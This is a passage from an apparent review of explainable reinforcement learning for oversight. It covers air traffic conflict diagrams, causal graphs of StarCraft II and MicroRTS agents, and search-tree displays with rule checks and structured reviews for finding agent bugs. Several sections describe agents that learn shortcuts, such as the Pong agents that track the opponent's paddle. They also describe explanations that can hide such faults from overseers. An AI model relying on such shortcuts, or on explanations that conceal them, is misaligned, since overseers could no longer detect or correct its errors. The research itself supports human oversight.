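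The diagram is a ring drawn around the aircraft the controller wants to move. Each point in the ring stands for a velocity, with its direction from the centre showing the heading and its distance showing the speed. The inner and outer edges mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly. Each nearby aircraft rules out a triangular region, and the remaining space contains the safe velocities.

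To find a triangle, suppose aircraft A has velocity v, aircraft B has velocity v_B, and the distance between them is d. As seen from B, A moves with velocity v − v_B. If both keep straight on, they will come within five miles when v − v_B points close enough to the line from A to B. The limit is an angle α on either side of that line, where

sin α = 5/d.

The velocities for which this holds form a wedge with its tip at v_B. The controller sees only the part of the wedge inside the ring.

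Suppose A is flying north at 400 knots and can fly between 360 and 440. B is 30 miles east and 30 miles north of A, flying west at 400 knots, so the two will meet in four and a half minutes. They are 42.4 miles apart, and α is about 6.8 degrees. At 400 knots, B's triangle covers every heading for A within about 14 degrees of north. If A keeps its heading, it would have to slow below 315 knots or exceed 508 to stay clear of B, and both speeds are outside the ring.

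A third aircraft, C, is 50 miles east-north-east of A, flying at 400 knots on a heading of 300 degrees. It is no danger to A on the present course, but its triangle covers headings from about 14 to 36 degrees right of north.

| Manoeuvre for A | Closest approach to B | Closest approach to C |
|---|---|---|
| Continue north at 400 knots | 0 miles | 10.8 miles |
| Slow to 360 knots | 2.2 miles | 6.3 miles |
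| Turn 20 degrees right | 7.4 miles | 2.2 miles |
| Turn 40 degrees right | 14.5 miles | 6.5 miles |
| Turn 20 degrees left | 7.4 miles | 19.1 miles |

If a program advises a turn of 20 degrees to the right, the controller can see that the point for that turn lies inside C's triangle. She can reject the advice without knowing how the program works, and she can also see that a left turn of the same size is clear. A written reason such as "turning right takes A behind B" would be true but would leave out C, the aircraft that makes the turn unsafe.

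Like Steamer's schematics, the diagram shows a relation that the operator would otherwise have to work out. But the triangles are correct only if the other aircraft fly straight at a constant speed and the position data are accurate. If C is about to turn, the safe space will change.

### An adviser in the controller's own style

MAHALO, a European research project that ran from 2020 to 2022, combined such diagrams with an adviser based on machine learning. The researchers wanted to know whether controllers need a system that solves conflicts as they would, one whose advice they can understand, or both. In simulations with professional controllers, the researchers varied these two qualities separately. The advice followed the individual controller's style, the style of a group of controllers, or a calculated optimum. The display showed the proposed manoeuvre alone, with a solution-space diagram,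 or with the diagram and a written explanation.

The results were mixed, and no single combination suited every controller. Even a clear preference for advice in the controller's own style would have been hard to interpret. If a controller usually turns aircraft behind crossing traffic, a program trained on her decisions may propose turning A to the right. She is likely to accept because she would have done the same, but she gains no second opinion. If she tends to overlook aircraft like C, the program may have learned to overlook them too. Distinguishing useful agreement from a shared mistake would require trials in which advice in her own style is wrong.

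The diagram can help with that mistake because it does not depend on her style or the program's. For the same reason, it cannot show her why the program chose a right turn. The triangles would look the same whether the program had compared every safe heading, copied her habits, or picked a turn at random.

### Seeing the problem and seeing the adviser's reasoning

To judge a single decision, an operator may only need to see the problem it addresses. The organisers of a 2019 National Academies panel pointed to successful systems whose algorithms were opaque to their users. The users could still judge a solution's quality because the display showed enough of its context.

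An air traffic experiment by Bass and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues summarise, compares the two kinds of information more directly. Coloured symbols showing the range of uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than the automation's estimate of probability did, whether or not the estimate came with the logic behind it. Projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy. This is only one study, reported here second-hand, but its results are consistent with the convoy experiment, in which RoboLeader's reasons stopped helping once participants could see both routes.

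An agent's reasons become more useful when the operator has to correct it or decide how far to rely on it later. In an example from Chen's group, an agent's plan respects three constraints, but an intelligence report it has not seen means that one of them no longer matters. A map of the mission would show the operator that the plan was workable, but she would need the agent's reasons to discover that it was avoiding something harmless. She could then tell it to drop the constraint and plan again.

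Operators in Tatasciore's task needed both kinds of display at once. The map showed the conditions that mattered and the graph showed those the Recommender had counted, so an operator could find the error only by comparing the two. A controller can make a similar comparison when a program's advice falls inside a triangle. However, few problems have limits that can be drawn on a ring around an aircraft, and someone approving a language model's plan will seldom have such a diagram to check it against.

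## StarCraft II agents explained by a causal graph

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players gather resources, build bases and send armies to destroy each other. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play a simplified version with four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training a soldier and attacking. Supply depots let a player support more soldiers, and barracks train them. The agent's training was model-free, meaning it learned what to do in each situation without learning a description of how the game works. It therefore had no planning model that could be used to explain, for example, why it had just built another depot. Madumal and colleagues instead drew a graph of causes and effects in the game, fitted equations to the agent's recorded play, and generated explanations from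 both.

### A graph with actions on its arrows

The graph has nine variables: the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks; the enemy's location; the number, health and location of the agent's own units; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The agent earns rewards by destroying enemy units and buildings, so the arrows end at those last two variables. An arrow from depots to soldiers means changing the number of depots can change the number of soldiers. So far, this is a structural causal model, a standard formalism in which each variable has an equation that calculates it from the variables that influence it. The arrows resemble those in Forbus's qualitative models, but the equations also give numerical values.

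Madumal and colleagues attached an action to each arrow. For example, depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains soldiers, so the equation

number of soldiers = F(depots, barracks)

applies only to that action. A variable that several actions can change has a separate equation for each. The result is an *action influence model*.

A person draws the arrows, and a program learns the equations, which only have to be accurate enough for explanations. During the agent's training, the program records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. If the action was to build a depot, the program uses that record to update only the equation for depots, whose input is the number of workers. Madumal and colleagues argue that a person can specify the direction of each influence much more easily than a program can learn a full model of the game.

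### Why depots and not barracks?

When someone asks why the agent built a depot, the program follows the arrows from depots to rewards. More depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. A *complete explanation* includes every variable along the way, with its current value.

In a large graph this could be too much to read. A *minimally complete explanation* keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables immediately before the rewards, and the rewards. (In model reconciliation the same term means the shortest sufficient set of corrections.) The direct effect gives the immediate reason for the action, and the end of the chain gives the goal, which psychologists have found to be the most important part of explaining an action. In the small StarCraft II graph, the rule removes nothing because army size is the only variable between depots and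 rewards. If another variable came between depots and army size, the shorter explanation would leave it out.

A *minimally complete contrastive explanation* answers the question "why not barracks?" by comparing the actual state with one in which building barracks would have been the right choice. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed ten units and seven buildings. The counterfactual state is identical except that it has three depots. The program puts only this difference into a template, which produces the answer that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

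The spectator never sees the numbers one and three, although they are the most informative part of the comparison. It is also unclear how the program arrives at three. According to the formal definition, the program keeps the current values of variables that come before the alternative action and simulates those that come after it. In the example, however, the number of depots changes even though depots are not in the chain for barracks, which runs from barracks to soldiers to rewards. Madumal and colleagues describe three as the optimal number at that moment, so the answer means roughly that the agent had too few depots by the standards of the fitted model.

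### Tests on six tasks and 120 people

An explanation model that cannot predict an agent's actions is unlikely to help a person predict them, so Madumal and colleagues used the equations to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, the program calculates the gap between the predicted and current values, then predicts the action with the largest gap. If the equations predict three depots and two barracks, and the agent has one depot and two barracks, the program predicts that the agent will build a depot. This rule assumes that the agent plays well and acts where the gap is largest.

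With the best of three fitting methods, the program predicted 94.7 per cent of the StarCraft II agent's actions. Random guessing would give 25 per cent if the agent took its four actions equally often. The program did less well on five standard test problems. It predicted 86.0 per cent of actions for an agent balancing a pole on a cart, but only 56.9 per cent for a two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method cannot handle accurately. Madumal and colleagues say these tests check whether the models are "faithful to the problem", which differs from checking whether they are faithful to the agent.

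They then recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group received no explanations. Another learned which variables each action was likely to increase. The other two could ask "why?" and "why not?" and received a sentence with the relevant part of the causal graph. One of these groups saw an abstract version, and the other saw a version that also included lower-level actions. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

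| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| Causal graph | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Causal graph with lower-level actions | 10.20 | 5.1 |

The group without explanations scored barely above eight, the score someone would get by answering "I don't know" every time. The group with the abstract causal graph did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed graph produced no significant improvement over either group. The numbers of correct predictions come from a second analysis, in which "I don't know" earned no points.

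Participants rated the abstract causal explanations higher than the lists of relevant variables for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the agent, even though the group given abstract causal explanations made better predictions.

Participants' trust in the agent did not change significantly either, on ratings of confidence, reliability, predictability or safety. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it played poorly, participants were right not to trust it more. In a later study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations reported significantly more trust and less mental effort.

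The predictions are hard to interpret mainly because the graph also teaches people about the game. A participant who learns that depots support soldiers and soldiers destroy buildings can predict what any competent player will do. To separate learning about the game from learning about the agent, a study could give another group the same graph as a guide to the rules, without mentioning the agent.

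In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) add that the next action can be easy to guess and may reveal little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach a goal. They propose also asking people to identify the agent's goal, or to say what change in the situation would make it act differently. The answer to the second question is closer to what an overseer needs to know before leaving an agent unattended.

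### Adding the next step

The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges the more basic problem that the equations in an action influence model describe the game and not the agent's policy. They can therefore explain why an action "would be a good idea", but not why the agent chose it.

The new method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent's recorded choices. The tree reaches an action through a series of tests, such as whether the agent has more than five soldiers, and a program can report those tests as reasons. The tree has only as many end points as the agent has actions, so that it stays readable. It still predicted the agents' actions better than the equations did on all six problems.

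| Problem | Action influence model, best fit | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Driving a taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Driving a car up a mountain | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Walking on two legs | 56.9% | 68.0% |

However, the explanation omits some of the tree's tests, because the program removes any variable that is not on the action's chain in the hand-drawn graph, treating it as causally irrelevant. This makes the explanation shorter and more sensible, but it can also remove evidence of a fault. For example, a decision tree fitted to the behaviour of the hospital robot that recharged whenever it saw a warning board might well include a test for the board. A designer would have no reason to draw an arrow from the board to the battery, so the program would delete that test from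 the explanation.

The word "distal" in the title refers to a later action that the current one makes possible. Thirty people had written 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour, and many mentioned what the agent would do afterwards, for example that it built barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In the new method, a neural network trained on sequences of play predicts the later action, and the program adds it to the explanation. One such explanation is that the agent trains soldiers because it has fewer than the optimal 18, and that training them will enable it to attack.

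In a study of 90 people, each participant saw three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation, and answered four questions about each scenario. The table shows the proportion of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

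Distal explanations did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only when the person and the agent were building together. In that scenario, participants had to say what they would do next themselves, not what the agent would do. The result is therefore good evidence that knowing an agent's next step helps people work with it, but weaker evidence that they understood its choices. Causal explanations had a less clear advantage than in the earlier study. They did better than no explanation only in the fight over the enemy base, and only in one of two statistical tests. The paper gives two figures for causal explanations in the first scenario.

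### Estimating the arrows from play

Both StarCraft II studies used graphs drawn by hand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a shortcoming, and the paper on distal explanations acknowledges that drawing graphs by hand may be impractical in larger problems. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) showed that a program could learn the causal structure from data instead.

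*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) objects that the statistical tests used to find such a structure are very slow. It also objects to attaching actions to arrows, because in a game with many units, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base shows only that attacking units attack, which a viewer can already see. The second objection applies more to experienced players than to beginners, who may not yet know what each unit does.

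CausalXRL's main test was on MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research. The map has 16 by 16 squares with 27 features each, so a single moment of play contains 6,912 values. Experts choose a much shorter list of features that people can understand. In MicroRTS, these are counts of each side's units by type, such as blue barracks or red heavy units. The agent is blue and its opponent is red.

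The program then estimates a causal effect for every ordered pair of features. To find the effect of blue ranged units on red heavy units, it fits a model that predicts the next change in red heavy units from all the current counts. It compares the prediction when blue ranged units are at their average with the prediction when they are one standard deviation above it, leaving everything else the same:

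effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Here f is the fitted model, x is the list of other features, 0 stands for the average value and 1 for the higher value. If the model predicts an increase of 0.2 red heavy units at the average and a decrease of 0.5 at the higher value, the effect is −0.7. The fitting method adds together many small regression trees and produces a range of estimates. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign.

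A *global graph* summarises these effects over all the recorded games and shows only which features influence which. A *local graph* uses the same fitted models for one moment of play and adds the size and direction of each effect. In one published example, red is building heavy units and blue is about to have barracks. The local graph has an arrow from blue barracks to blue ranged units and another, marked as a decrease, from blue ranged units to red heavy units. Zhang and colleagues read this as a strategy of building barracks and then ranged units to hold back the enemy's heavy units. In the game that followed, a blue ranged unit destroyed a red heavy one.

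The same graph has arrows in both directions between blue ranged and blue heavy units, each marked as a decrease. The arrows are meant to show that the agent has to choose which to produce, but one of the experts who later tried the system took them for a contradiction until the experimenter explained them. They are also among the least certain arrows, as both disappeared when Zhang and colleagues repeated the global analysis with a stricter 99 per cent interval instead of 95 per cent.

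A missing arrow can also mislead, because it may reflect a lack of data rather than a lack of influence. When the interval went from 90 to 95 per cent, the graph lost its arrow from red barracks to red heavy units, although barracks produce heavy units. It also lost the arrow from blue bases to blue workers, which only bases can produce. This is probably because the numbers of these buildings and units vary too little in the recorded games for a clear estimate.

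### How well CausalXRL predicts, and what experts made of it

Zhang and colleagues ran trained agents for 200 episodes in each of four environments and tested how accurately CausalXRL could predict the agents' actions. They compared it with a linear model and a decision tree.

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
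| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Two-player Pong | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| Simplified MicroRTS | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL was better than the decision tree by 1.9 to 5.7 percentage points at every task except the simplest, where the decision tree was better. CausalXRL was also faster than two standard methods of finding causal structure. On the 14 features of simplified MicroRTS, it took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for the other methods.

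These accuracies do not show how well a person could predict an agent by looking at its graph. The test used only cases in which the agent's action had a cause in the graph, and the prediction program also used features that the graph did not identify as causes. The graphs in this test also included the agent's action as a variable, whereas the graphs for MicroRTS players showed only numbers of units. Zhang and colleagues did not compare CausalXRL with action influence models because they consider that the two methods explain different things. An action influence model is used to answer a question about a particular action, while a viewer of CausalXRL's strategic graphs has to infer the action from the strategy.

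The expert study involved eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games, recruited through an email list for graduate students. They thought aloud while using the system in video calls. Each person also took a multiple-choice test, answering one set of questions with a local graph and another without it. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier moments and see a numerical importance score for each feature. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it was too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

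The questions also suited the graphs. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Someone with the graph could follow the arrows from the enemy's heavy units, while someone without it had to answer from experience. A correct answer therefore shows that experts can read the graph, which is necessary for it to be useful, but not that they could catch the agent's mistakes.

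The experts gave the local graphs an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent and 4.38 for confidence that it would act as explained. They rated the global graphs lower for having enough detail, at 3.75, and one expert wanted to see the direction of the effects. Nobody gave comparable trust ratings without the graphs, so the study cannot show that the graphs increased trust.

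### What people choose before the fitting begins

The designer of an action influence model chooses its arrows. The data can show that an arrow is weak, but fitting the model cannot add a missing one. If the StarCraft II agent attacked because of something outside the nine variables, the program would still explain every attack in terms of those nine.

CausalXRL estimates the arrows but depends on experts for the features. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing these features. Experts watch a sample of games that includes failures and rare events, and each suggests features independently. They then discuss their disagreements and vote, with each vote weighted by the expert's confidence. For example, if experts with confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 accept a feature and a third with confidence of 0.5 rejects it, the feature scores 1.5 out of 2, or 0.75. The group keeps features that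 score above a chosen threshold.

This should produce a better list than one researcher would alone. But experts look for features that could plausibly matter to the game, and a learned agent may respond to a feature that shouldn't matter. For example, experts watching the hospital robot could easily leave out the warning board.

The calculation also assumes that the list contains every relevant common cause. *CausalXRL* bases this assumption on the claim that the list includes all the relevant state variables. This is hard to accept for MicroRTS, because a count of units does not include their positions or health. Suppose the enemy reaches the agent's base, kills some workers and prompts the agent to build ranged units. If the list has no measure of distance, the program might identify the loss of workers as the cause of building ranged units. An overseer might then expect the same response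 to workers lost far from the base.

Zhang and colleagues deal with one common cause of this kind by including the time since the start of the game. Many events happen at similar stages of play, so without the time the program might draw arrows between them. The researchers leave time out of the local graphs to avoid confusing people. Other common causes remain a problem if nobody has measured them.

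### Good predictions for the wrong reason

Both kinds of graph record the agent's behaviour and are not derived from the neural network that chooses its actions, so even a complete list of features would not make them an account of its reasoning. Puiutta and Veith's survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classes action influence models as post hoc, meaning that a simpler model is used to explain one that is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues state that they intend their graphs to match what the agent does in the recorded games, not to recover its internal reasoning.

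The video game Pong shows why the difference matters. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, even though the obvious explanation of a good agent is that it follows the ball. The game's built-in opponent tracks the ball so closely that the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, the agents did no better than random.

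Suppose following the ball and following the opponent's paddle would produce the same move in 990 of 1,000 recorded moments. A model in which the agent follows the ball will correctly predict at least 99 per cent of the moves of an agent that follows the opponent's paddle. If the list of features includes both, only the other ten moments can show which one the agent uses. If the designer left out the opponent's paddle, the fitted model cannot reveal the mistake.

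Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem using a different kind of agent, which chooses its actions through a readable decision tree. The tree used the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. After the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's input features, the agent learned to play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. Leaving the opponent's paddle out of a causal graph, however, would only hide it from the overseer, and the agent would keep using it.

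Similar shortcuts appear in other games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agent on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the games easier, such as stopping the cars in a game about crossing a road, so added difficulty could not explain a worse score in those versions. Every kind of agent did worse overall. A separate study of 128 people indicated that humans could adapt to changes like these. Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to demonstrate such shortcuts. The readable tree had already pointed to the opponent's paddle, but hiding the paddle confirmed the problem and showed that ordinary neural networks shared it.

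These results show that high accuracy on recorded games cannot rule out a shortcut, though they do not show that the StarCraft II agent relied on one. CausalXRL's MicroRTS agents also played against only one opponent program, so even an accurate graph might not apply to an opponent with a different style.

Researchers can go beyond recorded play by interfering with the agent while it runs. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly altered agents' actions and fitted a simplified causal model to the effects on total reward. In tasks that included robot table tennis, this revealed the agents' biases and ways they failed. Altering actions shows only their effects, so researchers who want to find out what an agent's choices depend on have to alter what it sees.

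The StarCraft II explanation can be tested this way. It implies that the agent would have built barracks if it had had three depots instead of one, so a researcher could set up that state and let the agent choose. If the agent built another depot, the explanation would be wrong, however well the model had predicted the agent's recorded games. If it built barracks, the researcher would know that the choice depended on the number of depots, but not that the agent expected them to lead to a larger army. To find out whether it did, the researcher would need an agent that searches through future moves and displays them, or a way to look inside the network, such as a probe trained to detect a plan.

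## A learned game agent that shows its search tree

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a game agent that looks ahead before each move, and they displayed its search as a branching diagram. The branches are the agent's own calculations, so an overseer can look for the step where a decision went wrong. The causal graphs for StarCraft II, by contrast, came from fitting a model to recorded play.

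The agent plays Tug of War, a two-player game that the researchers made with the StarCraft II engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, a player can choose one lane and buy buildings there. Each building produces one unit per wave, which marches and fights without further orders. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

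### How the agent chooses a purchase

The agent works from a description of the game that people can read. It includes the health of every base, the buildings each player owns, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of each lane. Three learned components use this description:

- The *action ranker* estimates how good each purchase is. A player may have tens of thousands of options, so the search keeps only the best 20 for the agent and the best 10 for the enemy.
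- The *transition model* predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later for each of the 200 combinations. From each predicted state, the search keeps five purchases for the agent and three for the enemy, and predicts again. This gives 3,000 states two waves ahead.
- The *state-value function* estimates the agent's chance of winning from each of those 3,000 states.

The search then applies the minimax rule. It rates each purchase the agent could make by how the agent would fare against the enemy's most damaging reply, and chooses the purchase with the highest rating. This is cautious, because the players buy at the same time and the enemy cannot base its purchase on the agent's.

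The ranker and the state-value function are the same neural network, which learned by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second network, trained on recorded games, predicts the next state.

The diagram runs from left to right. Each state appears as a small map with a health bar for each base, and boxes between the maps show what the players buy. At first, the diagram shows only the line of play that the search rates best for both sides. The reader can then open the agent's second-best purchase, the third-best and so on. Each option also has a breakdown of the agent's estimated chance of winning, showing whether a win is more likely in the top lane or the bottom.

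### How one wrong prediction can reverse the choice

Suppose the agent's bottom base has 400 points of health left. The agent can buy marines to attack in the top lane or banelings to defend the bottom one. The enemy can attack in either lane. To keep the tree small, suppose each player can afford only one purchase in the second wave, so the branches don't split again.

| Agent buys | Enemy attacks | Bottom base after one wave | Bottom base after two waves | Chance of winning |
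|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines, top lane | Bottom lane | 100 | 450 | 75% |
| Marines, top lane | Top lane | 380 | 360 | 80% |
| Banelings, bottom lane | Bottom lane | 350 | 300 | 60% |
| Banelings, bottom lane | Top lane | 390 | 380 | 70% |

The worst result for marines is a 75 per cent chance of winning and the worst for banelings is 60 per cent, so the agent buys marines. But bases in this game cannot regain health, so the rise in health from 100 to 450 in the first row is impossible. If the correct figure is 20, and the state-value function gives that state a 25 per cent chance of winning, the worst result for marines falls to 25 per cent and the agent should buy banelings.

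A reader could find this error without knowing how the networks work, because the health bar grows between the second and third maps in the first row, the line of play that the diagram shows at the start. She could also confirm that the error mattered by correcting the figure and repeating the comparison, since each prediction in the tree was an input to the agent's choice. Correcting an arrow in a fitted causal graph would change only the description of the agent.

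Other errors would be harder to see. If the transition model had predicted 90 instead of 450, and the resulting state had scored 65 per cent, the agent would still have wrongly chosen marines. A fall from 100 to 90 breaks no rule, so to notice the error the reader would have to know the game well or wait to see what happened. An error that made banelings look worse than they are would be on a branch that the diagram doesn't show at first.

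### What the developers found

Three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers were the first to test the diagram. Over several sessions totalling about four hours, they looked for flaws in a collection of 13 games the agent had lost. They soon gave up on the early moves, where nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning, and concentrated on moves just before a sudden drop in that chance and moves where it varied sharply between purchases.

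Several of the flaws were in the transition model. It predicted that a badly damaged base would recover. In another tree, it predicted two enemy immortals, although the enemy had no building that could produce them. It also predicted different numbers of marines in the bottom lane on two branches where both players had bought only in the top lane, even though top-lane purchases cannot affect the bottom lane.

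Other flaws were in the scoring. On one branch the agent's base had almost no health left, so the game should have ended, but the search continued for another wave and assigned the agent some chance of winning. Lam and colleagues note that this might equally be a fault in how the program builds the tree. In another case, two nearly identical lines of play led to nearly identical states, but the agent predicted a win in the top lane after one and in the bottom lane after the other.

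To check how common the first flaw was, the team wrote a script that searched every tree from six lost games for bases that regained health. In four of the six, the agent had made this mistake shortly before it lost. This showed that the flaw recurred, but not that it caused any of the losses. The study also had no comparison group, and its participants knew the agent better than any ordinary overseer would.

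### Checking every branch with rules

The script led to a more general method. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) stored whole search trees in a database and let people write rules that no prediction should break. The program finds every violation and highlights it in the diagram, so nobody has to read thousands of branches.

The developers tried this on one lost game, in which the agent had made 103,520 predictions of a next state. About a quarter of them (26,540) wrongly had the enemy's top base regaining health. Yet this agent won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against opponents that did not plan ahead. An overseer therefore cannot judge how dangerous an agent is by counting its errors, and has to find out which errors change its choices.

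Some rules also test the state-value function, although nobody can read why it gives a particular score. For example, swapping the two lanes should swap the chances of winning in them. The program makes the swap, runs the networks again and reports any large difference from the expected result. This is an intervention on the agent, like removing the warning board in front of the hospital robot's lift. It can show that a score depends on something irrelevant, but it can't explain why.

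Seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course, but had never seen the game or the agent, then wrote their own rules after a 30-minute tutorial. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that should usually be true, and 16 were wrong. The wrong rules, about one in eight, would have raised false alarms. People can evidently learn to write useful checks quickly, at least for a simple game with known rules.

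### After-Action Review for AI

Overseers without training in AI may not know where to start with such a diagram. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, the reviewer then says what should happen, what did happen, why, and what they would change. At the end, the reviewer sums up what they learned about the agent.

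In the first of two studies, 11 students individually worked through a game, thinking aloud, with the trees on paper. Many said that the questions kept their thinking organised. But several became sure that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular base. The tree could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two waves ahead.

The second study divided 22 students into two groups. One saw the agent's search tree, including its predicted states, and the other saw only the same agent's possible purchases and their scores. In written answers about the agent's decisions, the group with the tree made 48 observations, inferences and reports of flaws that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the other group. Some students with the tree found wrong predictions, while the only flaws reported by those without it were disagreements with the agent's strategy,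 such as its failure to spend all its money. The students with the tree reported less mental effort but more frustration. The study was too small for a statistical comparison.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the review method in a larger experiment, reported in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. Everyone saw the same search trees for two decisions, and the trees contained ten known bugs. The 33 people in the review group answered the structured questions, could label each problem, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The other 32 looked for bugs however they liked.

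| Measure | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were correct (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Both percentages include partial credit for locating or describing a bug. All three differences were statistically significant. The review group's average recall was about three times as high. The paper's statement that this group was "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug is based on an odds ratio. The review group also spent more time on the task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the extra time.

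Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the bugs, although they knew the agent would lose. Conditions were also easier than in real oversight. Khanna and colleagues had exaggerated nine of the bugs by editing the displayed trees, because people in pilot tests rarely noticed the originals. Nobody in the group without the review found the only bug that was not exaggerated, a difference in the number of marines between branches that should have matched.

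### What pruning hides

The experiment's trees showed only five of the 20 purchases the agent had searched: the best two, the middle one and the worst two. The researchers made sure all ten bugs were in the visible part. Outside the experiment, a fault may be on a branch that the overseer's display leaves out.

She may not open the other branches even when she can. In the second study by Dodge and colleagues, 10 of the 21 participants with usable recordings only moved around the diagram or zoomed in. They never added anything to it, so they saw only what the designer had chosen to show first.

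The search itself also drops branches, so no display can show them. When students asked why the agent had not spent all its money, the reason may have been that the ranker gave low scores to the purchases that would have used the rest, and the search dropped them. For each dropped purchase, the agent has only a score and no predicted states that anyone could check. The same network ranks purchases and scores the final states, so if it undervalues a purchase, the error the overseer is looking for may also keep that purchase out of the tree. To examine such a purchase, she would have to force it into the search and run the search again, as the rover's operators could do with a missing drilling session.

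The remaining branches all end in a score from a neural network. One participant asked, "Where does the % come from?" The tree shows how the agent combined its estimates, but not what in the input led the network to produce them. A third wave of search would not solve this, because the longer branches would end in scores from the same network.

### Agents whose predicted states are unreadable

A reader can check predictions about Tug of War because its states contain familiar quantities such as health. MuZero, a planning agent that learned Go, chess and Atari games, has no such states. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes how it encodes the current position as a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state for each action it considers. MuZero is trained so that these numbers predict rewards, values and moves well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains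 that they need not contain enough detail to redraw the scene. MuZero's tree consists of branches it really computed, but a person reading it would find only numbers with no stated meaning, so the rule-checking method excludes such agents.

One remedy is to train a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into pictures of the game. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) did this for two board games and three Atari games. The agents with decoders played slightly better than ordinary ones at the board games, while the Atari results varied. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had found that a similar change to the training made MuZero's model more accurate. Adding a decoder therefore doesn't have to make an agent play worse, but the pictures could leave out something that the search uses.

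*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested pictures of this kind on 70 people. Its agent learned a world model, a network that predicts what the agent's actions will do, and practised inside it. The researchers added a reverse model that draws what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to take the action a person expected. Participants watched the agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, then chose the change from 16 possible answers. Those who saw the pictures were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who saw only the video and snapshots from it. The pictures helped least when the missing object was not needed for the recipe, where people were right 27 per cent of the time with them and 3 per cent without.

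This is better evidence for oversight than a trust rating, because participants had to find the cause of a failure. But the researchers deliberately trained the agents to be brittle, so the failures may have been unusually easy to trace to one object. This kind of agent also uses its world model mainly for training and does not search a tree before it acts, so the pictures came from the added model rather than from branches the agent had compared. The study did not test whether people could use the pictures to change the agent's behaviour, for example by putting the missing object back.

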